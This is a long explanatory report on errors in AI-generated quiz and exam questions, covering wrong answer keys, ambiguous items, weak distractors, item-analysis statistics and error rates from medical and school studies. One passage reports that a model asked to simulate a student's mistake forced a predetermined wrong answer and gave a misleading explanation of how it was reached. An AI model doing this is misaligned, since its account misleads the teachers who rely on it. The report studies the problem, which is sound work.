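# Errors in AI-generated educational questions and their effect on learners

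## What counts as an error in a generated question?

AI-generated educational questions are quiz and exam questions written by a large language model (LLM), an AI system that is trained on text and writes its output piece by piece. Teachers, publishers, exam boards and students use LLMs to write questions mainly because writing good ones by hand is slow. Question-generating programs existed before LLMs. In *From Model to Classroom*, Leite, Lopes Cardoso and colleagues (2025) describe early software that chose the wrong options for multiple-choice questions by features such as word frequency, and later, smaller language models that researchers trained on collections of existing questions. An LLM doesn't need to be trained on such a collection first. The user writes instructions in ordinary language, called a prompt, and usually gets a finished question within a minute.

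A prompt can include a source text or only specify a topic. Leite and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a children's story and asked for five questions in European Portuguese for eight-year-olds, each with one correct answer and wrong answers related to the story. In *Leveraging large language models to generate multiple-choice questions for epilepsy education*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave seven models a point of knowledge about epilepsy, a difficulty and a level of thinking, but no source text. They asked for one question with four options, one correct answer and a short explanation. The models had no web search, so the medical content had to come from their training. Prompting with only a topic probably makes false or outdated content more likely, because there is no source text to check the answer against.

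Test writers call a complete question an item. A teacher who asked for an item on the solar system might receive this one:

> Which planet has the most known moons?
>
> A. Jupiter (marked as correct)
> B. Saturn
> C. Uranus
> D. Neptune
>
> Explanation: Jupiter is the largest planet, so its gravity holds the most moons.

The opening question is the stem, the part of an item that poses the problem. In medical exams the stem is often a paragraph about a patient with a short question at the end. The option marked as correct, here Jupiter, is the key. The other three options are distractors, wrong answers meant to attract people who do not know the right one. The explanation is one kind of feedback, which is anything a learner is told after answering.

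This item is wrong to name Jupiter as the planet with the most moons. *Six Moons of Saturn* (Nemiroff and Bonnell, 2026) lists 293 confirmed moons for Saturn and 115 for Jupiter as of June 2026. But Jupiter led until 2019, when Saturn overtook it by 82 moons to 79 (Science News, *With 20 new moons, Saturn now has the most*). Jupiter regained the lead in February 2023 with 92 moons (Astronomy, *Jupiter now has 92 moons, surpassing Saturn for record*, 2023), but new discoveries had put Saturn ahead again by May (University of British Columbia, *Saturn now leads moon race with 62 newly discovered moons*, 2023). Text from all of those years is still in circulation, and a model trained on it could produce either answer.

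### Four levels of fault

A wrong key belongs with the gravest kind of fault, where an item contains something false. The falsehood need not be in the key. One of the generated questions in the Portuguese study was "Why did Mom get angry with the eldest daughter?", and a reviewer objected that the mother in the story was never truly angry with her. An explanation can be false as well, even when the key is right. None of this shows in the layout. Li and colleagues found that one model, Qwen3.8, followed the required format in all 60 of its items at the first attempt and keyed only 44 of them correctly. (Key accuracy, the share of items whose key experts judge to be correct, varied a great deal between the seven models.)

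An item can also have no correct option, or several, even if nothing in it is false. The example above would have no right answer if Saturn were removed from the options, and two if the stem were changed to "Which planet has more than 100 known moons?" *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), an audit of a large collection of exam questions that AI researchers use to test models, distinguishes these two cases from a wrong answer key. Leite and colleagues make similar distinctions and add a case in which the source text contains the answer but none of the options matches it. Their reviewers found that fault in questions by human authors too.

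It can be hard to judge whether a second option is defensible. Many exams ask for the single best answer, so distractors may be partly right. The US National Board of Medical Examiners, which produces licensing exams for doctors, gives an example in its item-writing guide (NBME, 2021). A man has had growing weakness in his limbs for four days, after a respiratory infection. All five diagnoses are somewhat likely, but the item works because experts would agree that Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder, is the most likely. If they disagreed about the ranking, the item would be faulty. Moore and Diana (2026) also point out, in *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items*, that two correct options are not a defect if the instructions let students select more than one.

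For the same reason, counts of wrong keys from different studies do not always measure the same thing. Li and colleagues classed a key as incorrect if it conflicted with accepted clinical evidence, if the explanation did not support it well enough, or if another choice was also defensible. Their figure therefore includes some items that the MMLU audit would have classed as having several correct answers.

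Item-writing flaws, which are breaches of established rules for writing items, are less serious individually. NBME divides them into flaws that make an item harder for reasons unrelated to its subject and flaws that help a shrewd guesser. For example, long, complicated options test reading speed, while a guesser can pick out a correct option that is much longer than the rest. Repairing the moons item by changing option B to "Saturn, which had 293 confirmed moons as of June 2026" would introduce this second kind of flaw. Both kinds cause construct-irrelevant variance, which *Assessing multiple-choice question quality in internal medicine* defines as a systematic distortion of scores by factors unrelated to what the test is for.

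Researchers often look for these flaws with a rubric of 19 criteria. Moore, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the Quality of Multiple-Choice Questions Using GPT-4 and Rule-Based Methods*, print the whole list. Some of its rules:

- The correct option should not be the longest and most detailed one.
- Options should avoid absolute terms such as "never" and "always", because students know that such statements are almost always false.
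- "All of the above" should not appear, because partial knowledge is enough to guess it.
- An item that asks for a single best answer should have exactly one.

Moore and colleagues treat an item with no flaw or one flaw as acceptable for class use and an item with two or more as unacceptable. The cut-off is easy to apply, and later researchers have built software around the rubric. But Moore and Diana object that a raw count gives a rare grammatical clue the same weight as a second correct answer. They also note that an absolute term may be proper in a mathematical statement. The larger gap for this report is that none of the 19 criteria covers whether the key is true. The moons item, with Jupiter as its key, appears to break none of them, so a low flaw count is weak evidence that an item is safe to learn from.

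Finally, an item can be true, unambiguous and well written and still test the wrong thing, or test it at the wrong level. Moore and Diana note that the rubric leaves out coverage of the content, fit with the curriculum, fairness, and the kind of thinking the item is meant to require. NBME illustrates the last of these with two items on blood clots in the veins. One names the condition and asks for the treatment, which a student can answer from memory. The other describes a 47-year-old woman who is short of breath and has pain in one leg the day after a ten-hour flight, so the student has to interpret the findings before choosing an answer. The recall item is fine in itself but becomes a fault when the exam was supposed to test clinical reasoning, and nobody can tell that from the item alone. Even with Saturn as its key, the moons item would be faulty in the same way if the lesson had been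 about how planets capture moons, because it tests memory for a ranking whose leader changed three times between 2019 and 2023.

### Three students and one wrong key

Suppose that three students meet the moons item in an online quiz that shows the key and the explanation after each answer.

Ana knows that Saturn has the most moons and chooses it, but the quiz marks her wrong. She may trust her memory and dismiss the quiz, or she may decide that she had it backwards. Ben has no idea, guesses Jupiter and gets the point, which gives him a reason to hold a false belief where he had none before. Chloe also picks Jupiter, then reads the explanation and comes away with a reason for the answer, that a bigger planet's gravity will hold more moons.

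If Ben remembers "Jupiter" next week, he has learned a single wrong fact. Chloe may have acquired a misconception, a false belief that a learner uses to answer new questions. If she were asked whether Earth or Mars has more moons, she would apply her rule that larger planets have more moons and choose Earth. Earth has one moon and Mars has two, according to NASA's *How Many Moons Does Each Planet Have?* Telling Ben about Saturn would correct his error. The same correction would fix Chloe's answer about Jupiter, but she might keep her rule and treat Saturn as an exception.

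A single answer sheet is not enough to distinguish these cases. University of Washington's *Understanding Item Analyses*, a guide for instructors, suggests that a wrong option many students choose may point to a common misconception. But a student can also choose Jupiter by guessing, by a slip, or from an old textbook that was correct when it was printed. To show that a learner has a misconception, a researcher needs at least one more question that the false belief would lead the learner to get wrong. An experiment that only repeats the original question can show only that the learner retained the wrong answer.

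### How a wrong key shows up in the answers

Two statistics describe how an item performs once students have taken it. The difficulty index is the share of test takers who choose the key, so despite its name, a high value means an easy item. Some testing offices instead use the percentage who answered incorrectly, as in Cal State East Bay's *Discriminative Item Analysis*. Discrimination is how well an item separates strong from weak test takers. The simplest way to calculate it is to rank students by total test score and subtract the share of the bottom group who chose the key from the share of the top group who did. Other versions correlate success on the item with the total score. Both measures of discrimination range from −1 to +1.

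A hypothetical class of 20 takes a test that includes the moons item. The ten students with the highest total scores and the ten with the lowest answer the moons item as follows.

| | Jupiter | Saturn | Uranus | Neptune |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten students | 1 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom ten students | 6 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Whole class | 7 | 12 | 0 | 1 |

With Saturn as the key, the item is good, with a difficulty index of 12/20, or 0.60, and a discrimination of 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. With Jupiter as the key, the same answers give a difficulty index of 7/20, or 0.35, and a discrimination of 0.1 − 0.6 = −0.5. Discrimination turns negative because the strongest students usually choose Saturn, the true answer, and lose the point, while weaker students are more likely to choose Jupiter and earn it.

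In a starker example from NBME, only 2% of test takers chose the answer marked correct and discrimination was −0.21, while 91% of the top group and 51% of the bottom group chose a different option. With that option as the key, the difficulty index rises to 76% and discrimination becomes positive. Two correct answers tend to be less obvious in the response data. In another NBME example, the top group split almost evenly, with 43% choosing one option and 40% choosing the key.

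Negative discrimination is useful for detecting a wrong key, but only when the stronger students know the right answer. If the whole class had studied from a book that put Jupiter first, the best students would choose Jupiter, discrimination would be high, and the question would look excellent despite its wrong key. The statistics are also available only after students have answered, and they require a group. When an LLM writes a new quiz for one student, there are no stronger and weaker students to compare.

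### Practice quizzes and graded exams

How much a fault matters depends on what the item is for. If the class of 20 above took the moons item in a graded exam, the wrong key would make 12 students lose a point they had earned and give a point to seven who had not earned it. That is unfair, and in a licensing exam it could be serious, but an examiner who sees the negative discrimination can reverse the damage by correcting the key and marking the papers again, or by leaving the item out. If the students never see the key, there is also little reason to expect that it taught them anything, although they have still read the distractors.

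In a practice quiz, the score hardly matters, but students learn from the answer key. Everyone who looks at the feedback sees Jupiter wrongly marked as the answer, including the 12 students who knew it was Saturn. Correcting the key afterwards helps the next class, but not students who have already closed the quiz, unless someone tells them about the correction.

The seriousness of smaller faults also depends on whether a question is used for an exam or for practice. A correct option that is noticeably longer than the others spoils an exam question, because students can get the point without knowing the subject. In a practice quiz, those students still read a true answer, though they make less effort to recall it. Plain recall questions, which NBME considers unsuitable for important exams, may be the better choice for practice. Many real quizzes count towards a grade and also show the answers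 afterwards, so a wrong answer key can both distort grades and teach students something false.

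## How often is the marked answer wrong?

Clinicians who checked 420 AI-generated questions about epilepsy judged the marked answer to be wrong in 69 of them, or about one in six. Li and colleagues, who published these results in October 2026, had given seven models the same 60 writing tasks. Anthropic's Claude-5 marked the correct answer in 59 of its 60 questions (98%), while ByteDance's Doubao-2.1 did so in 37 (62%). Because the models differed so much, the average error rate mostly reflects which seven the researchers chose.

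### Seven models and 60 tasks

The tasks covered basic knowledge, clinical cases, treatment decisions, and diagnosis with follow-up, with 15 tasks in each category. Every model received every task once, in a separate exchange, with the same prompt and no web search. If an item lacked the required structure, the researchers sent one standard request to fix it. They did this for 22 items, 10 of them written by Claude-5, and changed nothing else before the review.

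Before anyone scored the items, the team wrote down what each one should test and which answers were clinically acceptable, based on current guidelines and textbooks. Two clinicians then reviewed the items without knowing which model had written them. They settled disagreements about answer keys by discussion and referred the rest to a senior specialist. This is a fairly strong design for comparing models, since every model was given the same topics and the reviewers could not adjust the standard to fit what they read. Its main weakness is that each model attempted each task only once, so the study can't show how much the counts would change on a second run.

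Some of the 69 "wrong" keys may be true, because Li and colleagues also count a key as wrong if the item is ambiguous or the key is poorly supported. A student who met such an item might still learn something true, but might also learn a bad argument for it or have a good answer rejected. The number of false keys is therefore probably lower than 69, but the published figures don't show how much lower because they don't divide the 69 by reason.

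A correct key was rarely enough to make an item ready for class. The reviewers rated only two of the 420 items usable without revision, both written by OpenAI's GPT-5.6, and another 119 usable after minor changes. They wanted substantial changes to the other 299. At least 230 of those had a correct key, and the main problem was weak distractors.

### What a perfect score on 60 items can prove

Two studies of eye disease from the same year report much better results. *Benchmarking publicly accessible large language models for high-myopia multiple-choice question generation* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on severe short-sightedness. *Evaluating large language models for diabetic retinopathy multiple-choice question generation* (Qin, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested five on retinal damage caused by diabetes. Both used nearly the same design as the epilepsy study, with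 60 tasks in four areas, one prompt and two specialists who did not know which model had written what. They also counted ambiguous keys, and keys that clashed with their explanations, as wrong. The two studies share an author, Ligang Jiang, so they are not fully independent.

The table gives the number of wrong keys per 60 items, with the model version in brackets.

| Developer | High myopia (Jiang and colleagues) | Diabetic retinopathy (Qin and colleagues) | Epilepsy (Li and colleagues) |
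|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0 (ChatGPT-5.4) | 0 (ChatGPT-5.4) | 3 (GPT-5.6) |
| Google | 0 (Gemini 3) | 0 (Gemini 3) | 6 (Gemini-3.5) |
| Anthropic | not tested | not tested | 1 (Claude-5) |
| Moonshot | 3 (Kimi K2.5) | not tested | 3 (Kimi-K3) |
| DeepSeek | 1 (DeepSeek) | 2 (DeepSeek-V3.1) | 17 (DeepSeek-V4) |
| Alibaba | not tested | 5 (Qwen3-Max) | 16 (Qwen3.8) |
| ByteDance | 3 (Doubao) | 5 (Doubao) | 23 (Doubao-2.1) |
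| All models | 7 of 300 | 12 of 300 | 69 of 420 |

A model that scores 60 out of 60 can still have an error rate above zero. If a model marks the wrong answer on 1% of items in the long run, it has a 55% chance (0.99⁶⁰) of getting 60 in a row right. That chance falls to 16% if the true error rate is 3%, and to about 2% if it is 6%.

A 95% confidence interval is the range of rates that fit the observed result reasonably well. For 60 correct keys out of 60, Qin and colleagues give an interval of 93.98% to 100%, so a model with no observed errors could still have a true error rate of up to about 6%. ChatGPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 each had a perfect score in both eye studies. If the two diseases are treated as a single subject, each model has 120 correct keys in a row, and the same formula lowers the upper limit on the error rate to about 3%. A model would need about 380 correct keys in a row before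 the interval excluded error rates above 1%.

The ranking at the top of the epilepsy study is similarly uncertain. Claude-5 made one key error and GPT-5.6 made three, but the intervals for their accuracy (91.14% to 99.71% and 86.30% to 98.29%) overlap so much that the study gives little reason to prefer either model's keys. The interval for Doubao-2.1 ends at 72.91%, below both of these, so chance is unlikely to explain its lower accuracy.

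Stronger models have come out since all three studies. They probably mark the wrong answer less often on tasks like these, but it would be hard to show this with another test of 60 items per model, because the best older models already made almost no such errors.

### Why were the epilepsy keys worse?

Models from almost every developer in the table did worse on epilepsy, although Li and colleagues tested newer versions. DeepSeek's wrong keys rose from one or two to 17, and Google's from none to six. So many companies are unlikely to have made their models worse within a few months, so the difference probably comes from the subject, the settings or the reviewers.

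Epilepsy may be a harder subject to write about. The International League Against Epilepsy, which sets the terminology, revised its classification of seizures in 2025, and Li and colleagues followed the newer recommendations when their references disagreed. A model trained mostly on older texts could therefore mark an answer that was right a few years ago but is now wrong. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not report how many of the wrong answers were out of date.

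The settings differed too. For the eye studies, the researchers used the public chat sites and selected a "thinking" mode, in which a model works through a problem before it answers. Li and colleagues used the companies' programming interfaces and kept the settings the same wherever they could, which may have meant less reasoning for some models. Alibaba's model took about 22 seconds per item in the diabetic retinopathy study, while its successor took about seven seconds in the epilepsy study, where the items were roughly three times as long. This is weak evidence, because differences between the versions or the servers could also explain the faster answers.

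The epilepsy reviewers may well have been stricter than those in the other two studies. Jiang and colleagues' specialists rated between 78% and 92% of each model's items usable without changes, and Qin and colleagues' specialists between 80% and 90%, while the epilepsy reviewers accepted 0.5% overall. All three teams reserved this category for items that scored five out of five, so the difference reflects both how readily reviewers gave the top mark and the items themselves. Stricter reviewers may also be quicker to decide that a second answer is defensible. Separating the effect of strict reviewing from that of bad items would require giving different panels the same questions, which none of the three teams did.

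Li and colleagues and Qin and colleagues each report agreement between their two reviewers as a coefficient with a confidence interval for each of six qualities. Five of the six coefficients and their intervals are identical to three decimal places across the papers, even though one pair of reviewers rated 420 epilepsy items and the other rated 300 items on eye disease. Separate ratings are very unlikely to produce this match, which may be a copying error in one of the papers. The coefficients describe the five-point ratings rather than the key judgments, so the match does not directly undermine the count of 69 wrong keys. But the figure of two usable items in 420 depends on those ratings, and it would be unwise to rely on it until someone explains the match.

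### One exam, three error rates

Results from 2023 are now weak evidence of what models can do, but they still show how much an error rate can change when people count errors differently.

For *Advantages and pitfalls in utilizing artificial intelligence for crafting medical examinations*, Klang and colleagues (2023) had OpenAI's GPT-4 write 210 new questions in five fields, using an existing medical exam as a pattern. Five specialists from those fields reviewed the questions without knowing where they came from. The paper's abstract reports one false question, a rate of 0.5%. But *Large language models for generating medical examinations* (Artsi and colleagues, 2024), a review of such studies, lists 14 questions with wrong answers for the same exam.

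Klang and colleagues' results can reconcile the two figures. They report one item with a "completely mistaken answer" and another 13 with more than one possible answer, either because the stem left out clinical information or because the options were too similar. That makes 14 items, and the column in the review's table covers "alternative answers" as well as wrong ones. Artsi and colleagues do not show how they got their number, but they probably added the two counts, since Eyal Klang is an author of both papers.

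| What counts as an error | Items out of 210 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| A completely mistaken answer | 1 | 0.5% |
| A completely mistaken answer, or more than one possible answer | 14 | 6.7% |
| Anything that needed revision | about 32 | 15% |

The 2026 studies required a key to be the only defensible answer, so 6.7% is the figure to compare with theirs. It may be slightly too low, because it may not count two items with questionable keys that Klang and colleagues print. One asks for the most common cause of anemia in children, but its key is true only of newborns. The other also asks about children, but its intended answer is Ménière's disease, which typically begins between the ages of 20 and 60. Neither can be the single completely mistaken answer, which was in surgery, and it is unclear whether they are among the 13.

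Another of their examples suggests that expert reviewers also make mistakes. In the question, a 45-year-old woman has a clot blocking the superficial femoral vein in her leg. GPT-4 marked anticoagulation, treatment with drugs that stop clots from growing, as the right answer. Klang and colleagues objected that this is the treatment for a clot in a deep vein, and they rewrote the question with an anti-inflammatory drug as the answer. But the superficial femoral vein is a deep vein despite its name, so GPT-4's answer was very probably right and the correction wrong. Expert judgment is still the best standard for counting errors, but the counts will include some of the experts' own mistakes.

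*ChatGPT 3.5 fails to write appropriate multiple choice practice exam questions* (Ngo, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) reports that reviewers classed 15 of 60 immunology questions (25%) as having wrong or misleading answers. In early 2023, the researchers pasted study guides of four to 12 pages into ChatGPT 3.5 and asked for four questions at a time, with explanations for the correct and incorrect answers. Only 19 questions (32%) were fully correct, but that figure understates how often the marked answer was right. The other 26 questions needed substantial changes, and 19 of those had correct marked answers but didn't explain why the distractors were wrong.

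Ngo and colleagues' 25% is not quite a wrong-key rate either, because it includes items with a correct key but a false explanation. But one of the items they print as needing changes asks which cells present antigens (the fragments that trigger an immune response) to T cells. The key is dendritic cells, though according to ChatGPT's own explanation, B cells, another option, do too. Under the 2026 studies' criteria, that key would presumably count as wrong.

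The clearest failure in the paper is a question that asks for a rare inherited immune deficiency, but all four options fit that description. ChatGPT marked one as correct and explained that the others were also inherited immune deficiencies, "but they are caused by different genetic defects". Including a source text in the prompt did not prevent this error, because the problem was the choice of options, not a missing fact.

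The scoring rule also pushed the figure up, because Ngo and colleagues used the worst of four reviewers' scores for each item. If each reviewer independently objected to 7% of the items, about 25% of the items would have at least one objection. Real reviewers tend to object to the same items, so the effect would be smaller. Still, a rate based on the worst of four scores is not comparable with one based on a single specialist's judgment or a consensus.

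The review by Artsi and colleagues also gives a higher figure, 58%, that is not an error rate. Its table lists wrong or alternative answers in 29 of 50 items from another early test of ChatGPT. Cheung, Lau and colleagues (2023), who ran that test in *ChatGPT versus human in generating medical graduate exam multiple choice questions*, did not count wrong answers. Five assessors scored 50 questions by ChatGPT and 50 by people on a scale from zero to ten, in random order and without being told who had written each one. Cheung and colleagues then paired the questions that drew on the same textbook passage and compared their average scores. ChatGPT's question scored higher on the quality of its options in 21 of the 50 pairs, and lower or the same in the other 29. The review's other figures for this study match Cheung and colleagues' scores in the same way. A correct question would therefore be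 listed as having a wrong answer if the options in the paired human question scored slightly higher.

Without such figures, little of the early evidence remains. Artsi and colleagues found eight studies from 2023, but four of them had no independent evaluation of the questions. In one of the other four, on dermatology, five of the 40 items were inaccurate.

### Mathematics, science and other school subjects

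Medicine dominates these counts, and the studies of school subjects mostly measured something other than wrong keys.

*EDUMATH* (Christ, Molitz and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models write math word problems with worked solutions for US pupils in grades 3 to 5. A problem passed if it was solvable with one correct answer, had an accurate and readable solution, suited the age group and matched a given curriculum standard. Three OpenAI models from 2024 and 2025 had pass rates of 92% to 93%, while four general-purpose models that anyone can download had pass rates of 64% to 89%.

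The 7% to 8% of OpenAI problems that failed include some with correct answers, because problems also failed for confusing reasoning or for being on the wrong topic. The judge, a language model, could also have passed some wrong answers. On a sample of 100 problems, it agreed with two human annotators 75% of the time on average, about as often as they agreed with each other (76%). The share of wrong answers could therefore be higher or lower than the failure rate.

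Teachers did check the keys in an older and much smaller study, *Math Multiple Choice Question Generation via Human-Large Language Model Collaboration* (2024). Four current or former mathematics teachers each made five questions with GPT-4 and accepted 14 of the 20 sets of stem, key and explanation. One rejected key gave the price of a car after one year when the question asked for the price after two. With only 20 sets, the true rejection rate could have been from about 15% to 52%, and some of the rejections were for faults in the stem.

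The best available figure for school science is indirect. Schroeder, Ambarwati and colleagues (2026), in *A Benchmark for LLM's Understanding of Middle School and High School Science*, used Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 to write more than 2,000 questions with answers, based on US science standards. Three other models judged whether each answer was accurate and whether the question fitted its standard. They disagreed on 45 middle school items and 44 high school items, roughly 4% of each set, and the researchers removed those items. The true rate of wrong answers could be higher, since three models can make the same mistake, or lower, since some of the disputes may have been about the standards. A former science teacher later reviewed 240 of the remaining items, but only for their fit with the standards.

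Schroeder and colleagues then had nine models answer the remaining questions. The best model matched the stored answers about 98% of the time on the first try, and there was only one question that nearly all the models got wrong. If many of the stored answers had been wrong, strong models should have matched them less often, so the result suggests a low error rate after filtering, at least for errors the models don't share. It is weak evidence about the error rate without filtering, as when a teacher asks for a quiz and uses the first result.

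None of these studies covers history or language teaching, so applying the medical error rates there would be a guess. A question about the date of a treaty resembles the recall questions in medicine, but one about the main cause of a war seems more likely to have two defensible answers. The error rate would then depend heavily on whether the reviewers counted such questions as errors.

### From a rate per item to a quiz

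Even when few items have a wrong key, a quiz with many items can be likely to contain at least one. If each item has a probability *p* of a wrong key, and errors are independent, that likelihood for a quiz of *n* items is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The table applies this formula to four of the error rates in the epilepsy study.

| Wrong-key rate | 10 items | 20 items | 100 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.67% (Claude-5) | 15% | 29% | 81% |
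| 5% (GPT-5.6 and Kimi-K3) | 40% | 64% | 99% |
| 10% (Gemini-3.5) | 65% | 88% | over 99% |
| 38.33% (Doubao-2.1) | 99% | over 99% | over 99% |

At an error rate of 5%, a 20-item quiz will contain one wrong key on average and has a 64% chance of containing at least one. Even at 1.67%, a student who does 20 items a day will probably have met a wrong key by the end of the third day. The perfect scores in the eye studies do not rule out a similar risk, because 60 correct keys out of 60 cannot exclude a true error rate of 6%. At that rate, 71% of 20-item quizzes would contain at least one wrong key.

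These chances apply to unchecked items and to wrong keys in the broad sense, so some of the errors would be ambiguous questions rather than false answers. Daniel Remick, the immunology study's senior author, says in Medical Xpress' *Study finds AI language model failed to produce appropriate questions, answers* that students lack the expertise and may not find the errors.

The assumption of independence is probably false. In the GPT-4 exam, up to 30% of the surgery items had some kind of problem and none of the psychiatry items did. Wrong keys may also cluster by topic. If half of all topics had a 10% rate of wrong keys and the other half had none, the average rate would still be 5%, but the chance that a 20-item quiz on a single topic contains a wrong key would fall from 64% to 44%. The average number of wrong keys per quiz would still be one, but quizzes on the error-prone topics would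 average two and the others would have none.

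## What else goes wrong, and why?

A teacher who deleted every question with a wrong answer key from a generated quiz would still have faulty questions left. Some would have wrong options that nobody would choose, some would give the answer away, and some would ask about a missing diagram. Each of these faults usually does less harm than a wrong key, but together they are more common.

### Nine question generators for teachers

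*An Effectiveness Study of Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025) audited nine websites that turn uploaded course material into multiple-choice quizzes. Prices ranged from free to $1,200 a year. One site mentioned teachers' help in developing its tool, and none mentioned a testing expert.

The auditors uploaded PDFs of three of their own lessons from a college course on classroom assessment. Each tool wrote 10 items per lesson, for a total of 270. After a joint practice session, three pairs of raters checked the items against 16 item-writing guidelines, recording only whether an item met each one. Every pair included a psychometrician, a specialist in educational measurement, who had taught with the same lessons. The team had classified each guideline as major or minor, and an item that broke even one major guideline counted as having a major problem.

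By this standard, 216 items (80%) broke at least one guideline. The auditors judged 199 of them (73.7% of the total) likely to cause major measurement error, meaning that scores would partly reflect something other than knowledge. The other 17 had only minor problems, and the remaining 54 items were usable as written. The best tool produced 17 flawed items out of 30, and the worst produced 28.

| Most common faults | Items | Share of 270 |
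|---|---|---|
| Options of noticeably different length | 81 | 30.0% |
| Not exactly one correct answer | 72 | 26.7% |
| Implausible distractors | 64 | 23.7% |
| Wording that hints at the key | 44 | 16.3% |
| Options that are not the same kind of thing | 37 | 13.7% |

An item can appear in several rows. The second row combines items that have two correct answers, no correct answer or the wrong option marked as correct, so it is roughly comparable with the broad wrong-key counts from medicine. Its figure is higher than the 16% average in the epilepsy study, even though every tool had the lesson to work from.

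The 73.7% is a prediction from a checklist, since no students took these items. The auditors did not score any human-written items the same way, and they point out that people also often make the correct option too long. The tools date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may do better, and most of the websites did not explain what technology they used. Still, high rejection rates also occur outside these nine products, as in one data science course that discarded two thirds of its generated items.

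### Distractors that nobody would choose

One of the tools wrote a question about the components of a learning objective, a statement of what students should be able to do after a lesson. The correct answer was one of these components, but the distractors were literacy skills such as spelling and pronunciation, so a student who had never seen the lesson could have picked the odd one out. The auditors traced the distractors to sample literacy objectives in the uploaded text, so the tool had used relevant words without accounting for what they were examples of.

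Implausible distractors make guessing easier. A learner who guesses blindly on a four-option item has a 25% chance of being right, but ruling out two absurd distractors raises that to 50%. The epilepsy reviewers, who were judging much newer models, also complained mainly about weak distractors.

Writing a good distractor requires knowing which mistakes students make, while answering the question does not. *FoundationalASSIST* (Worden, Heffernan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of 1/2 + 1/3, where the answer is 5/6. Students who add the top numbers and then the bottom numbers get 2/5, so 2/5 is a good distractor. The option 1/5 is also wrong but doesn't correspond to any obvious mistake. A model can't work out from arithmetic alone which of the two will attract students. It would need records of students' answers, which public datasets have rarely included together with the full text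 of the questions. Models have therefore probably seen little of this data in training, though nobody has shown that this is why their distractors are weak.

Worden and colleagues tested whether models can predict which wrong answers students choose. They used the answers of 5,000 students to school mathematics problems, mostly for grades 6 to 8. Four models that anyone can download received a problem, its key and its existing distractors, and had to name the wrong answer that students chose most often. Accuracy reached 47.9%, against 35.8% for random guessing. When the task was to name the wrong answer that students chose least often, the models fell 15 percentage points below chance. A result that far below chance suggests that wrong answers a model treats as implausible are often ones that students find tempting. A version of one model that reasons step by step before it answers had the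 lowest accuracy on distractors, 20.5%.

*Take Out Your Calculators* (2026) reached a similar result by having models take mathematics tests as simulated students. Their most popular wrong answer matched the real students' on about 31% to 47% of the items, depending on the model, only modestly better than chance. Yet the same simulations predicted quite well how hard each question would be, with correlations of up to 0.82. Most of the models that were weaker at mathematics also simulated students better than the stronger ones did. If that pattern holds more generally, better models will not necessarily write better distractors. Both experiments used downloadable models rather than the strongest commercial ones, so the percentages may be out of date. But the gap between solving problems and predicting mistakes had already appeared in *Exploring Automated Distractor Generation for Math Multiple-choice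 Questions via Large Language Models* (2024), where human evaluators found that models wrote mathematically valid distractors without fully capturing common student errors.

Reading tests show the same weakness. *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels* (2026) compared how often simulated and real test takers chose each distractor across 502 reading comprehension items, and found a correlation of 0.315. A useful distractor should also attract weaker students more than stronger ones, and on that measure the correlation was only 0.086. A model can therefore give some indication of whether a wrong answer looks plausible, but almost no indication of which students it will mislead.

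Asking a second model for alternative distractors may not help much. *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options* (2026) reports that when several models were given a question and its answer and asked for "good distractors", their distractors resembled one another but mostly differed from those people had written. The models' distractors aren't necessarily worse, since human writers also guess at what students get wrong. But when two models produce the same distractor, that isn't evidence that students will fall for it.

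### Can a model make mistakes on purpose?

One way to get better distractors is to have the model work through the problem as a mistaken student would, then use its answer as a wrong option. This is harder than just producing a wrong answer. In *Many Paths to the Same Mistake*, a 2026 experiment on student errors, researchers told models to act as a confident seventh grader and make a single plausible mistake. In one problem, the correct answer was 10 and the target was a student's wrong answer of 4. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 10, then added another step to force the answer to 4. The 4 may still be a good distractor, because a real student gave that answer, but the model's explanation would misinform a teacher about how the student got it.

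Yang and Li (2026), in *Taxonomy-Targeted Error Generation for Quantitative Reasoning*, asked OpenAI's GPT-5 for wrong solutions to 20 college-level problems. They requested one solution for each of five kinds of error, including a slip in arithmetic, a misconception and "structural blindness", a failure to see how the parts of a problem fit together. GPT-5 could give the correct answers, but a person judged that 18 of its 100 wrong solutions did not contain the kind of error requested. For structural blindness, half of the solutions did not. When GPT-5 judged the solutions instead, the mismatch rate was only 8%, so a model may be too lenient when it checks its own mistakes.

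Zengaffinen, Opedal and colleagues (2026) found in *Can LLMs Model Incorrect Student Reasoning?* that models writing distractors typically solve the problem correctly first and then simulate misconceptions. Their distractors improved when the prompt included the correct solution. Yang and Li got less encouraging results in a larger experiment. With the correct answer in the prompt, the success rate rose from 55% to 62% for a combination of two older OpenAI models and from 58% to 63% for GPT-5-mini, but fell from 63% to 62% for GPT-5. Each percentage covers just 100 attempts on the same 20 problems, so these differences could easily be due to chance. Adding a second model that rejected bad drafts and sent the first model the reasons helped more, raising success by 9, 7 and 3 percentage points respectively over a single draft from a model given the answer.

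*Beyond Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that distractors are more plausible and varied when the prompt shows worked examples and asks for the reasoning behind each wrong option. But most of the scoring was automatic and based on how closely the wording matched existing distractors, so a new distractor that many students would choose would score badly. There is fairly good evidence that models are poor at predicting student errors, and weaker evidence that asking for reasoning improves their distractors. To settle the second point, researchers would have to give students distractors written with and without that reasoning and count how many students chose each.

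### Two right answers, or none

Suppose that a model writes this item:

> Which number is a factor of 24?
>
> A. 5
> B. 6 (marked as correct)
> C. 8
> D. 9

If a question asks which number divides 24, offers both 6 and 8, and accepts only 6, a student who chooses 8 loses a point for a correct answer. A likely cause of such errors is the demand for plausible distractors. A distractor has to look right to someone who half knows the subject, and the more plausible it is, the greater the risk that it is true. A human writer faces the same problem but may check each option against the question. In *Beyond Fine-Tuning*, models that received only a plain instruction sometimes included the correct answer among the distractors. Worked examples made this much rarer, but the researchers still found it hard to verify that a plausible distractor was false.

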